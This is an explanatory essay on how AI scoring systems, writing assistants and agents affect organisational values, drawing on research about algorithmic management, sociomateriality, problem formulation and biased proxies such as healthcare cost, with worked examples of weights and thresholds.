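# How AI at Work Fixes or Changes What an Organisation Values

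## Organisational values and AI in everyday work

An organisational value is a standard of what is good or important that guides the choices people make in an organisation and the reasons they give for them. An airline may value both safety and punctuality, but on a foggy morning somebody has to put one first. Organisations now leave some of these choices to AI systems, which rank job applicants, score employees, recommend the next task, draft letters and sometimes carry out whole tasks. Each use puts some aims ahead of others, whether or not anyone chose the order. People disagree about what then happens to the organisation's values. They might become fixed as they were when the software arrived, shift without anyone deciding that they should, or remain open to debate and revision.

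### What an organisation says and what it does

Bourne and Jenkins (2013), in *Organizational Values*, describe organisational values as general values that "guide organizational members in their selection or evaluation of behaviour". Espedal's review of the field, *Research on Values Work*, notes that classic definitions distinguish values from wants by defining values as what is desirable, rather than merely desired. For example, a team may want to go home early without treating leaving early as a standard for judging anyone.

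An organisation's espoused values are the ones it says it holds, and its enacted values are the ones that show in what it does, especially when it has to trade some of one good thing for more of another. The distinction goes back to Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two theorists of organisational learning, who in 1971 began advising on a project to train school administrators as reformers. In a passage Gall quotes from their 1974 book, they suggest that people struggle to learn new ways of acting mainly because they already have theories that determine their practice. They called these "theories-in-use" and distinguished them from the "espoused theories" that people use to describe and justify their behaviour.

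One of the Resource papers in action research distinguishes a theory consistent with what people say from another consistent with what they do, and notes that few people are aware that the two differ. This is more than a gap between talk and action, because the actions follow a theory too. A plant manager who always keeps the line running has a coherent priority, even if he would sincerely deny it, and an observer can work it out from his decisions.

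The gap between companies' official values and their employees' experience looks wide. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* compares large companies' official values with employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. It gives each official value a weight (one of four listed values counts for more than one of nineteen) and correlates that weight with how favourably employees wrote about the value. Across nine common values the correlations were all very weak, and four were negative. The article's summary that there is no correlation is slightly too strong, because a footnote reports statistically significant results for agility, innovation and respect, but the correlations are still too weak to make official values a good guide to life inside a company.

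Bourne and Jenkins divide organisational values more finely, into four forms. The forms differ in whether a value is already embedded in the organisation or only intended for it, and in whether it is held collectively or is a sum of individual views.

| Form | What it is | Orientation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espoused | What senior managers advocate | Intended | Collective |
| Attributed | What members regard as typical of the organisation | Embedded | Collective |
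| Shared | What members themselves hold, added up | Embedded | Aggregated |
| Aspirational | What members think the organisation ought to value | Intended | Aggregated |

All four may largely overlap, or the espoused values may drift away from the other three. Bourne and Jenkins aim to explain the movement between such states. None of the four exactly matches enacted values. The Glassdoor reviews come closest to attributed values, because they record what staff believe about their employer, and staff can be wrong. So a designer who wants to build "what the company values" into an AI system will get different answers by asking executives, asking staff or examining the record of past decisions.

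### Where values come from

On one account, leaders choose an organisation's values in advance, write them down and try to bring behaviour into line. Johnson & Johnson's chief executive did this in 1943 when he set out the company's principles in a credo. MIT Sloan Management Review likewise advises companies to spell out the conduct that each value calls for, as the biotechnology company Biogen does when it explains that "pioneering" includes being open about what one does not know. If this account is right, putting a value into software mostly means finding the written statement and setting a target to match it.

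On the other account, values emerge from what people say and do at work, and nobody needs to have the finished value in mind at the start. Gehman, Treviño and Garud (2013), in *Values work*, studied how an honour code developed in a large business school. They use the term "values work" for four kinds of effort: dealing with "pockets of concern", tying local concerns together into networks that act, performing the resulting practices, and circulating talk about the value.

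MBA students at Penn State's Smeal College of Business began a movement for an honour code in the early 2000s. Undergraduates petitioned the deans, and one of them later recalled that students had witnessed cheating and found it hard to take action in the existing system. The college adopted the code in 2006, and committees for staff and students followed. The same former student credits the support of the college's Board of Visitors, whose members included a financial-services executive, with getting the code adopted. Students raised the concern, but the authority came from above, so it is doubtful that either a bottom-up or a top-down account is enough by itself.

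The emergent account makes it hard to say that a practice falls short of a value, because it treats the value as simply a pattern of sayings and doings. *Research on Values Work* makes this objection to Gehman and colleagues, and widens their definition to include what people find desirable, so that members can still imagine acting otherwise. *‘Making a Difference’* (Albu, 2018), a study of a cooperative, adds that values can disorder an organisation as well as order it.

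Organisational values emerge largely through sensemaking, the process by which people work out together what is happening and what it calls for. *Organizing and the process of sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes this as turning circumstances into a situation that people comprehend in words and can act on. Suppose a packer's output drops by a fifth. Her supervisor might put it down to slacking, careful packing or a broken conveyor, and each explanation brings a different value into play. If a dashboard has already labelled her "underperforming", the supervisor can still reject the label, but the conversation starts from it. Cases like this draw some scholars to sociomateriality, the view that one cannot understand social practices at work apart from the material things, including software, that go into them.

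### Software that does managers' work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, tasks that managers otherwise do. According to the essay *Algorithmic Management*, Lee and colleagues first developed the concept in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft run their workforces without a traditional employment relationship. Researchers have since studied the practice in warehouses, factories and shops. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed this research and found six functions, two each for directing, evaluating and disciplining workers.

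Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending. Restricting means showing workers only certain information and allowing only certain behaviour. One hospital restricted the loading requests of its pharmacy assistants' robots in real time to help patients waiting for prescriptions, which made the assistants' work more intense. Recommending means offering suggestions that steer workers towards the decision the system's designers prefer. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to decide which messages to answer first. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more predictive of a need for emergency aid than "suicide", and the new ordering helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

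Evaluation works through recording and rating. Recording means monitoring and reporting detailed data, often as the work happens. In one large warehouse, a handheld scanner logged lateness and time spent searching the wrong bin, calculated a score and alerted a manager when the score stayed low. Rating turns such data, or the opinions of customers and colleagues, into a measure of present or future performance. One company combined ratings of each contractor's work, skills and personality with their compliance with budgets and deadlines into a single "kharma" score, so someone had to decide how much each should count. Contractors with high scores got better access to projects.

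The last pair, replacing and rewarding, covers discipline. Replacing means removing underperforming workers quickly or even automatically, as when ride-hailing platforms deactivate drivers with low passenger ratings. Rewarding means giving high performers more work, pay or recognition, sometimes through a game. One employer ran a basketball-themed contest for its salespeople, in which warm leads were "layups" and cold calls were "jump shots".

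Kellogg and colleagues call these systems "contested instruments of control". They start from the assumption in labour process theory that employers' and workers' interests conflict, so their review gives more room to harms than to benefits. They also report that Amazon Mechanical Turk and CloudFactory offered similar kinds of small online tasks, but Mechanical Turk workers had to be constantly on call while CloudFactory workers could choose their hours more freely. Systems that perform the same functions can therefore serve different priorities.

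People also remain more involved than the word "algorithmic" suggests. *Algorithmic Management* notes that, in most known cases, the software is set up for human managers to step in when it prompts them. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a two-year study of Amazon warehouses that included interviews with 16 workers, found discrepancies between the labour the tracking system recorded and the labour workers had actually put in, which people had to resolve.

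How common all this is depends on the definition. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers and found that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey covered 15 uses, including allocating work schedules, and counted tools that don't involve AI. Only 35% of the European firms had tools for evaluating workers. Desmarais (2025) reports a study for the European Commission which found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. This lower figure is probably the better guide to how often software takes over a decision.

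### Scores, drafts and actions

Only some AI systems used at work manage people. It helps to distinguish three kinds of system, because priorities enter each in a different place.

- **Scoring systems** turn a case into a number, a rank or a category. The priorities sit in what the score predicts or measures and in how much each feature counts.
- **Writing assistants** draft, summarise and edit text. They affect which considerations appear on the page and how strongly the text puts them.
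- **Agents** take a series of actions towards a goal, such as looking up a customer's record, issuing a refund and sending the email. Their priorities show in what they do when instructions conflict or run out.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 32% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week in August 2026. Writing is the most common use. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter, 51% of users turned to AI for writing and editing and 16% for automation, the category nearest to agents. Surveys of users miss some of AI's role at work, though, because a scoring system may rank an employee every week even if she never opens an AI tool.

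### Three claims and how to test them

The claim that **AI freezes values** is that setting up a system fixes a ranking of aims, and that the system keeps applying this ranking after circumstances and opinions change because the organisation finds it too expensive or difficult to alter. Evidence for the claim would be a priority that persists because of the system even though the people responsible no longer endorse it. Stability alone is not enough, since people may still agree with the ranking. It would count against the claim if an organisation changed its mind and then adjusted the software without unusual expense or difficulty.

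The claim that **AI redefines values** means that, as staff work with a score or machine-written text, a value gradually comes to mean something different to them or to matter more or less than before. The change is called value drift if nobody decided on it. A rise in the measured number does not establish that a value has changed, because workers can pursue a target they privately think is silly. Better evidence would be a change in how they trade off aims, or in the reasons they accept, that also appears in cases where the system is not used. Ideally, a similar team without the system would show no such change.

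The claim that **AI can keep values open to argument** is about what is possible, so one well-documented success would support it, though it would take many to show that the approach works generally. The claim relies on contestability, meaning features of a system and its setting that let people challenge it effectively. Good evidence would be a case where people challenged a priority itself, not just one decision, and the organisation either revised it or gave reasons for refusing. The existence of a complaints channel is weak evidence. Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said their firms had at least one measure to govern algorithmic management, and almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers, but the OECD says that researchers still need to measure whether such steps work.

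More than one of these claims can hold in the same workplace. A call centre might keep the same formula for good service for ten years while its staff gradually redefine "good service" as whatever the formula measures. To detect that change, a researcher needs to know what the staff meant by good service before the formula was introduced, and the values page on the company's website is unlikely to show this.

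## In what sense AI takes part in an organisation's values

If the call centre switched off its formula after ten years, staff might return to their old idea of good service, or they might keep hurrying callers off the line even though nobody timed the calls any more. Researchers who think that AI takes part in an organisation's values can mean at least four different things by this, and what they mean affects which result they should expect.

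### A tool, a script, a practice or an agent

On the tool view, software passes on the aims of whoever uses it. A manager wants shorter calls, and the scoring software helps her get them. Without it, she would still want shorter calls but would pursue them less efficiently. A rival product might be cheaper or more accurate, but it would not change her priorities.

The inscription view focuses on the designers instead. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich used the word "inscription" for the way designers build a picture of future users, including their skills and motives, into an object. She compared the result to a film script because it sets out parts for people to play. Her colleague Bruno Latour gave the example of hotel managers who attach heavy weights to room keys because guests ignore polite requests to leave the key at the desk. Guests then hand in their keys to be rid of the weight,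 whether or not they care about the hotel's losses. Without the weight, keys go missing again. Likewise, if a call centre's software was built on the assumption that short calls are good calls, removing it would remove the pressure to keep calls short, and a replacement would bring in another vendor's assumptions. Users can also ignore or rework a script, so the designers' intentions are a poor guide to what will happen.

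Wanda Orlikowski and Susan Scott have done most to develop the practice view, which holds that software is one element of a practice that helps to make up what people value. Staff, callers, headsets, timers and coaching sessions together produce "good service" every day. Removing the software may not change what good service has come to mean, because coaching and habit sustain that meaning, or it may leave staff unsure what good service now requires. The same change could also have different effects in two offices.

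Finally, on the agent view, a system has dispositions of its own, meaning stable tendencies to settle conflicts between aims in a particular way. These may differ from what its user or designer intended. A disposition doesn't imply a mind, since even salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, but it is easy to assume that a system with dispositions also has a mind. *Rethinking How We Theorize AI in Organization and Management*, a critical review of leading management journals, identifies anthropomorphism as one of two core assumptions in the field's theories of AI, along with rationality. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, distinguish a machine's observable behaviour from the intentions and understanding that people read into it, and the agent view needs only the behaviour.

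| View | Source of the priority | After removal | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | Same aims, less efficiently pursued | Same aims |
| Inscription | The designer | The pressure goes | A new designer's assumptions arrive |
| Practice | People and things together | The new meaning may persist or become unclear | Depends on the workplace |
| Agent | The system's own tendencies | The tendencies go, though staff may have picked some up | Different decisions under the same instructions |

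One system can fit several rows, and removing it is a rough test of which ones apply. If calls stay short after the formula is removed, the practice view may be right, or the managers may have wanted short calls all along. Experiments can control for this better than workplaces can. Yasseri and colleagues describe one in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely, with varying levels of automatic help for braking and steering. The experimenters kept watching after they switched the help off, and found effects on how drivers returned each other's concessions. A measure of immediate performance would have missed these effects. The same design could work for organisational values, though a habit of giving way is a much smaller thing.

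### Sociomateriality and performativity

In *Sociomateriality*, Orlikowski and Scott (2008) start from a review of 2,027 articles published over ten years in four leading management journals, of which only 100 directly addressed technology. One explanation they offer is that scholars take technology for granted because they think of it as a utility, like electricity.

Orlikowski and Scott sort existing research into two groups. Some researchers treat technology and organisations as separate things and ask how one affects the other, for instance whether scoring software shortens calls. Others study how the two change each other over time, as when the software changes how staff talk, and staff find ways round it that lead managers to change the software. Orlikowski and Scott object that both groups assume technology and organisations start out separate. Their alternative, sociomateriality,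 takes the practice as the basic unit and treats people and technology as inseparable within it.

Schultze, van den Heuvel and Niemimaa (2020), in *Enacting Accountability in IS Research after the Sociomaterial Turn(ing)*, borrow an example to show how strong this claim is. Someone dying of cold finds a store of wooden tennis rackets and burns them to keep warm. Most of us would say that she is burning tennis rackets. On the strong relational view, the rackets are firewood, and only a person who abstracts from her situation can call them sports equipment. Schultze and colleagues also quote Latour, who ridicules explaining a battle by first imagining naked soldiers, then a heap of tanks and uniforms, and then a relation between the two.

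Applied to values, this means that staff work out what a good call is as they make, score and discuss calls. They do not start with a finished idea of one, which software then measures well or badly. This view adds equipment to the account of values as emerging from what people say and do, and it leaves it just as hard to say that a whole call centre is wrong about what good service is.

The best support for the practice view comes from cases where the same technology had different results. In Shove, Baeriswyl and Orlikowski's *An Interview with Wanda Orlikowski*, she recalls a consulting firm that deployed thousands of copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing information, which its consultants barely used. At a company she calls Zeta, customer support staff took up the same program, and their way of working changed through many small shifts over the two years she studied them. The comparison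 counts against the idea that the software's design settles the outcome, though it can't show what made the difference at Zeta, because two organisations differ in many ways.

Performativity is the capacity of a description, model or measure to help bring about what it describes. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances perform an action rather than describe one, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. Sociologists of finance later extended the idea to models. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found that option prices in Chicago moved closer to those given by the Black-Scholes formula as traders adopted it, and that the fit worsened after the crash of 1987. Using a model can therefore help to make it accurate, but the effect may not last.

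In the call centre, a model might rate short calls as good. Managers would then coach staff towards high ratings and promote those who got them. The people who remained would be good at short calls, and new recruits would learn from them. When the vendor retrained the model on the calls of staff with the best records, it would rate short calls even higher than before, without anyone having lied or cheated.

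Sociomaterial scholars often use "performativity" more broadly, to mean the way practices bring people, things and their boundaries into being. The narrower claim is easier to test, because a researcher can check whether the world has come to resemble the model. The two uses are close in Orlikowski and Scott's study of online hotel reviews.

### AI in the making

In 2025 Scott and Orlikowski applied their approach to AI. In *Exploring AI-in-the-Making*, Scott summarises it as treating AI as "phenomena in-the-making" rather than a "thing", which directs attention to what people and systems do and what follows from it. They recommend a genealogical method, which in social theory means tracing how something that now seems natural came about through particular decisions and accidents.

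A genealogy of the call centre's score would cover who labelled the training calls as good or bad, what older checklist they had in mind, why the vendor chose its default settings and what supervisors did with the first results. It would continue after launch, because each new use changes what the system is in practice. Scott links this to accountability. If people keep remaking the system, somebody could be held accountable at many points, not just at the original design.

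The method should help to find priorities that nobody remembers choosing. But as Orlikowski acknowledges in her interview, algorithms, data and platforms increasingly operate where a researcher watching people at work can't see them. A call centre, for example, may have no access to its vendor's training data. Even when a genealogy shows how a priority arose, it may not show that the AI system was necessary.

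Mohanty and Grundstrom's *The Making of AI's Identity for Organizational Transformation* (2025) is an early example of this kind of research. It is an ethnography of how an AI system's identity inside an organisation took shape over time through interactions with domain experts. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, Marta Stelmaszak, Mayur Joshi and Ioanna Constantiou make a related but less philosophical argument. They define AI as an organising capability that arises only when humans and algorithms work together. Uber's matching algorithm, for example, decides nothing until drivers and riders use the app. They add that AI can change an organisation's goals by revealing new patterns, nudging priorities or narrowing attention. That is plausible, though their examples illustrate cooperation between people and algorithms better than a change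 of goals.

### More than a tool

The journal *Strategic Organization* devoted its May 2026 issue to intelligent technologies. The opening piece, *From tools to constitutive forces* (2026), defines them as AI-based systems that generate, adapt and act on outputs through inference that goes beyond rules specified in advance. *Fading into insignificance* (2026) argues that mainstream organisation theorists have wrongly left such systems out of their theories. Orlikowski and Scott had criticised the neglect of technology in general in a similar way eighteen years earlier.

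An editorial in the issue, *Beyond the tool view of AI* (2026), comes closest to the subject of values. AI systems produce claims about what is likely, optimal or true from patterns in data, whereas professionals rely on training, experience and judgement of the situation. The editorial therefore proposes viewing organisations as places where "competing epistemic regimes" (rival ways of establishing what is true) struggle for legitimacy. For example, a nurse may think a patient is getting worse when a model puts the risk at 3%. If managers require a written reason when she overrides the model but not when she follows it, they have decided which kind of evidence needs defending, and that is a choice about values even though everyone involved wants the patient to live.

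*A time for monsters* (Faraj, Perez Torrents and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models fit none of the usual categories, because they lack intentions and experience yet are "too generative to be dismissed as mere tools". The word "monster" comes from the philosopher Donna Haraway, who uses it for things that cross accepted boundaries. The paper concentrates on analogies. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers, and in the textbook example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Such regularities let a model produce comparisons across fields that no single expert knows. Some will be trite, such as likening a performance dashboard to a car's instrument panel, but even that comparison has a slant, since it implies that the numbers show the organisation's condition and that the person reading them should be steering.

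Their remedy is "dialogical vetting", in which people repeatedly question an output, reframe it and test it against what they know of the situation. This seems sensible, if slow. But Faraj and colleagues explain the models' analogies only by statistical patterns in text. They leave out the later training in which developers reward some answers over others, which probably matters more for a model's priorities.

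The issue is mainly a source of hypotheses. *Generative AI and the social fabric of organizations* (2025), another of its essays, warns that short-term measures of productivity, creativity and employment can hide how AI affects relations at work. If so, researchers need long-term studies with better measures, which essays can't replace.

### Can code contain a value?

Some philosophers of technology think it is a mistake to talk of embedding values in AI. They argue that a value is something people consider important and whose meaning they keep reinterpreting. If "AI" means the code, it cannot contain a value, because code does not consider anything important. If "AI" means the whole arrangement of code, designers, users and customers, it does contain values, but only because it includes people who have them.

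A 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker gives the argument some support. They ran a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology on a social network, and fewer women than men saw it. Young women are more expensive to reach because advertisers of consumer goods value them as an audience, so an algorithm that keeps advertising costs down ends up reaching more men. Nobody needed to write a preference for men into the software, and the gap could close without any change to the code if other advertisers lost interest in young women.

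The argument refutes the view that a programmer can build fairness into a system and then leave it to run, but it doesn't show that the code contributes nothing. An auction that awards ad space according to bids and expected clicks ranks revenue above reaching an even spread of viewers, and a rule that reserved space for each group would rank them differently. A ranking of aims set in the system can usefully be called a configured priority. It can exist without the software valuing anything, while people supply the reasons for the ranking and judge its results.

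### Hidden people and tangled causes

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects to the assumption, shared by critics and enthusiasts, that AI is a thing. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), she asks how this assumption became uncontroversial despite the many controversies about AI. She argues that a stable image of AI enables further investment in the associated techniques, and that even controversy can reinforce the image. A sentence such as "AI changed our hiring values" leaves out the vendor who sold the system, the executive who bought it and the people who labelled its data.

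This charge is fair against much writing on the subject, and especially against the agent view. Writers can fix much of the problem by naming the particular system and the people who configured it. But a manager with a complete list of those people still would not know how the system will treat a case that none of them foresaw. She would have to test the system, and the results might surprise its makers too.

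Critical realists have a different complaint. They hold that reality exists independently of what people observe or believe about it, and that researchers should infer the mechanisms behind events. Schultze and colleagues place them among those who write "socio-materiality" with a hyphen, to keep human and material contributions distinct. If the two are inseparable, a manager whose staff have started rushing callers cannot ask whether the software or the bonus scheme is to blame. Stephen Barley described a version of this problem in 1988, warning that if technology and organisation share a definition, "it often becomes difficult to decide where technology stops and organization begins".

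Suppose calls last nine minutes on average, and fall to seven when a manager introduces a score and a bonus tied to it. Removing either the score or the bonus brings calls back to nine minutes. By that test each accounts for two minutes, a total of four, which is twice the actual change. There is therefore no good answer to how much of the change is due to the software. Still, by treating the two as separate and removing one at a time, the manager has learned that removing either fixes the problem. The sociomaterial scholars are right that causes at work often do not divide neatly, but the critical realists have the better working method for questions about what to remove or replace. Critical realism does not lead back to the tool view either. Carrigan (2024), in *Against an instrumentalist understanding of AI*, draws on critical realist work to reject that view, and wants scholars to place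 AI within the longer history of digitalisation and platforms.

A person who takes part in an organisation's values can also take responsibility by giving reasons, accepting blame and apologising. *Who Produces?* describes a growing mismatch in software and other office work, where AI systems help to produce code, documents and analyses while people and organisations remain accountable for them. Faraj and colleagues ask who bears responsibility when a model's analysis guides a decision. None of the four views requires the system to bear it, because they concern what the system contributes to the result, and a system can contribute a great deal while being unfit to answer for any of it. This is uncomfortable on the agent view, because the accountable person may have to answer for the system's tendencies, which she neither chose nor knew about.

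### One refund policy in three forms

Under a retailer's policy, staff should refund faulty goods within 30 days, or later in exceptional circumstances, but refuse dishonest claims. A customer returns a broken kettle on day 34 and explains that she was in hospital. How much does it matter whether the retailer applies its policy through a printed rulebook, a scoring model or a language-model agent?

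The rulebook adds fixed wording that the clerk and the customer can both point to. It also adds categories, because day 30 now differs from day 31. People seldom notice this. emlyon's *New article by Jaekyung Ha in Organization Theory* summarises an argument that many technologies help to construct categories, and that how far people perceive this depends partly on how much they anthropomorphise the technology. A rulebook gives them little reason to anthropomorphise it. The clerk still has to decide whether a hospital stay is exceptional, and two clerks may disagree.

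The scoring model estimates the probability that a claim is dishonest, and the retailer refuses claims above some threshold. The threshold implies an exact ratio between the harms of two possible mistakes. Let *h* be the harm of refusing an honest customer, *d* the harm of paying a dishonest one and *p* the probability of dishonesty. Refusing does less expected harm than paying when *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, or when *p* is greater than *h* / (*h* + *d*). If the probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 20% therefore treats refusing an honest customer as a quarter as bad as paying a dishonest one, and a threshold of 80% treats it as four times as bad. The rulebook contains no such ratio, and the manager who picks the threshold may not realise that she is choosing one. The hospital stay can affect the score only if somebody made it an input.

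The agent can read the customer's explanation, decide which records to open, judge whether her circumstances are exceptional, issue the refund and write the email. It exercises the clerk's discretion as well as applying the rules, so the fair comparison is with a rulebook and a clerk together. They differ partly in scale, because a lenient clerk affects only her own queue, while a lenient model affects every branch that uses it. The agent's intermediate outputs can also matter. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a planning agent's output can become the structure of a task, a reviewing agent's critique can become a criterion for decisions, and an entry in memory can become what the system treats as true from then on. If the agent records the woman with the kettle as someone who makes late claims, the note may count against her next year, when nobody remembers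 about the hospital.

Inscription and practice are enough to explain what the rulebook and the scoring model add. To test whether the agent view is also needed, the retailer could give 1,000 old claims to two models with identical instructions and the same records. If the models agree, there is no need to refer to dispositions. If one consistently approves more of the ambiguous claims, even after the retailer rewords the instructions, part of the retailer's generosity comes from its choice of model. The retailer could then give the same claims to its clerks, before they start using the agent and again a year later, to see whether their judgements of what counts as an exceptional circumstance have moved closer to the model's.

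## How an organisation's priorities are built into an AI system

Before the retailer runs its old refund claims through two models, it has already decided to automate refunds, defined a dishonest claim, written instructions and shortlisted the vendors. These decisions affect who gets a refund, and each can set a configured priority. Some of these priorities are stored as numbers in a file that a manager could look up, while others show only in the pattern of the system's decisions.

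### From a goal to something a computer can predict

Problem formulation means turning a goal into a task for software, usually predicting some variable. An employer who wants "good" salespeople may settle for predicting sales figures, because they are easier to measure than a pleasant manner. The software then gives a lower rank to applicants who would treat customers well but sell slightly less, although nobody decided that kindness matters less than revenue.

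In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) report on six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

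Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and took this to mean that the dealer could arrange finance for the person. The task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them. But few dealers shared their approval records, so the data scientists used credit scores as a proxy for dealer approval. CarCorp could not lawfully get exact scores from the credit bureaus without people's consent, and had only rough ranges for about a tenth of its leads. Business analysts then pointed to market research suggesting that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the task became to predict who scored above 500.

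The matching version and the credit-score version would have favoured different people. Matching would have given most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would also have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices. The credit-score cut-off would have excluded everyone with a score below 500, even people similar to those dealers had financed before, though it might have pushed dealers to consider customers unlike their usual ones. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer. Nobody at CarCorp explicitly debated which was fairer, and the project moved from one version to the other because data was missing and it was convenient to have only two categories.

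The model never worked because too many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cut-off, and the company halted the project. The study therefore can't show how the cut-off would have affected borrowers, but it shows how a proxy can displace a goal before any software goes live. When an analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell low credit scores from slightly higher ones, and no longer mentioned how hard it is to say what makes a lead good.

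Even the form of a model's prediction can affect whom an organisation selects. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on choosing taxpayers to audit, in which a model could predict either how many dollars a person had misreported or whether the amount exceeded a threshold. Switching between these options, which both seem suited to catching tax evaders, greatly changed who faced an audit.

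### When cost stood in for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to choose them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used algorithm, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

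The researchers examined the records of 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Ranking patients by predicted cost therefore underestimated Black patients' need.

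Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When it predicted active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The chronic-conditions model was less useful to a hospital worried about large bills, because its highest-risk group accounted for only 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model. Doctors' discretion made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each level of predicted cost.

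The researchers call cost a reasonable target, since the programmes aimed partly to save money. An outsider cannot tell from the software alone whether a hospital cares mainly about cost or wants to find the sickest patients but measures sickness badly, so they have to ask the people responsible. In this case, the manufacturer's response offers some evidence. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then helped the researchers develop a target combining cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a new method could identify the least biased of three targets from 1,024 patients' records, 3% of those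 available.

Priorities also enter an AI system through its training examples. Passi and Barocas note that police records show arrests rather than crimes, so a model trained on them partly learns whom the police chose to arrest. Testing the model on more police records will not reveal the problem, because they contain the same distortion. A company that trains a model on its own past decisions passes on the values those decisions reflect, including any it would not want to write down.

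### Weights at a complaints desk

Suppose a complaints desk rates each case from 0 to 1 on revenue at risk, urgency and the customer's vulnerability, and deals with cases in order of this score:

score = 0.5 × revenue at risk + 0.3 × urgency + 0.2 × vulnerability

Case A comes from a large corporate customer annoyed about an invoice. Case B comes from a frail pensioner whose phone line keeps failing.

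| Case | Revenue at risk | Urgency | Vulnerability | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The corporate customer comes first under the original weights, but the pensioner comes first if the desk moves 0.2 of the weight from revenue to vulnerability. With the weight on urgency fixed at 0.3, the order changes when the weight on revenue falls below about 0.43. A manager might think 0.45 and 0.40 equally sensible, but her choice between them determines which customer is served first.

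The ratio of two weights determines how much of one aim the system will trade for another. Under the original formula, the difference between no vulnerability and extreme vulnerability counts as much as 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 on the revenue scale. If 1 on that scale means £10,000 at risk, the desk treats a customer's extreme vulnerability as worth £4,000 of revenue. With the alternative weights, the figure is about £13,300. Although a weight of 0.2 looks harmless, few managers would want to put either figure in a policy document.

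The exchange rate also depends on how the desk defines its scales. Suppose the company wins some larger customers, and an analyst redefines a revenue rating of 1 to mean £20,000. Case A's revenue rating falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and case B's from 0.2 to 0.1. With the weights unchanged, their scores are now 0.335 and 0.41, so the pensioner moves ahead, and an auditor who checked only the weights would miss the change.

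Adding the ratings together is also a choice, because a high enough revenue rating can outweigh any vulnerability rating. A customer with the maximum rating for vulnerability and zero for everything else scores 0.20, and ranks below a customer with 0.41 for revenue and zero for everything else. A company that wants to put vulnerable customers first, however much money is at stake, needs a rule that sorts cases by vulnerability before revenue.

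Finally, the company has to set a threshold. Suppose the desk uses the original weights and makes same-day calls to everyone who scores above 0.45, which includes both customers. Then two members of staff go on leave, the manager raises the threshold to 0.55 to keep the workload manageable, and the pensioner has to wait. The manager was thinking about staffing, but she has also changed how the company treats vulnerable customers. Like the retailer's refund threshold, this one implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers call the problem of weighing these mistakes inductive risk. *Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* argues that explaining a system's values after the fact works well for problem formulation but not for inductive risk.

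### Goals that organisations leave unresolved

Companies long handled complaints without stating what a customer's vulnerability was worth in pounds. Richard Cyert and James March explained how in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a firm as a coalition of people with different goals that usually operates without deciding whose goals come first. They called this the quasi-resolution of conflict, and it was part of a wider attempt to describe how people really make decisions. Augier (2009), in *Cyert March and the Carnegie School*, explains that Cyert, March and their colleague Herbert Simon thought economists left too little room for limited attention and human mistakes.

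Several habits let firms leave conflicts between their goals unresolved. Departments look after different aims, so the sales team can pursue revenue while a customer care team helps vulnerable people. Firms only have to meet each aim to an acceptable level rather than maximise it. Managers also attend to goals one at a time, such as revenue after a bad quarter and vulnerable customers after an embarrassing newspaper story. These goals may conflict, but the conflict seldom comes up in a single meeting.

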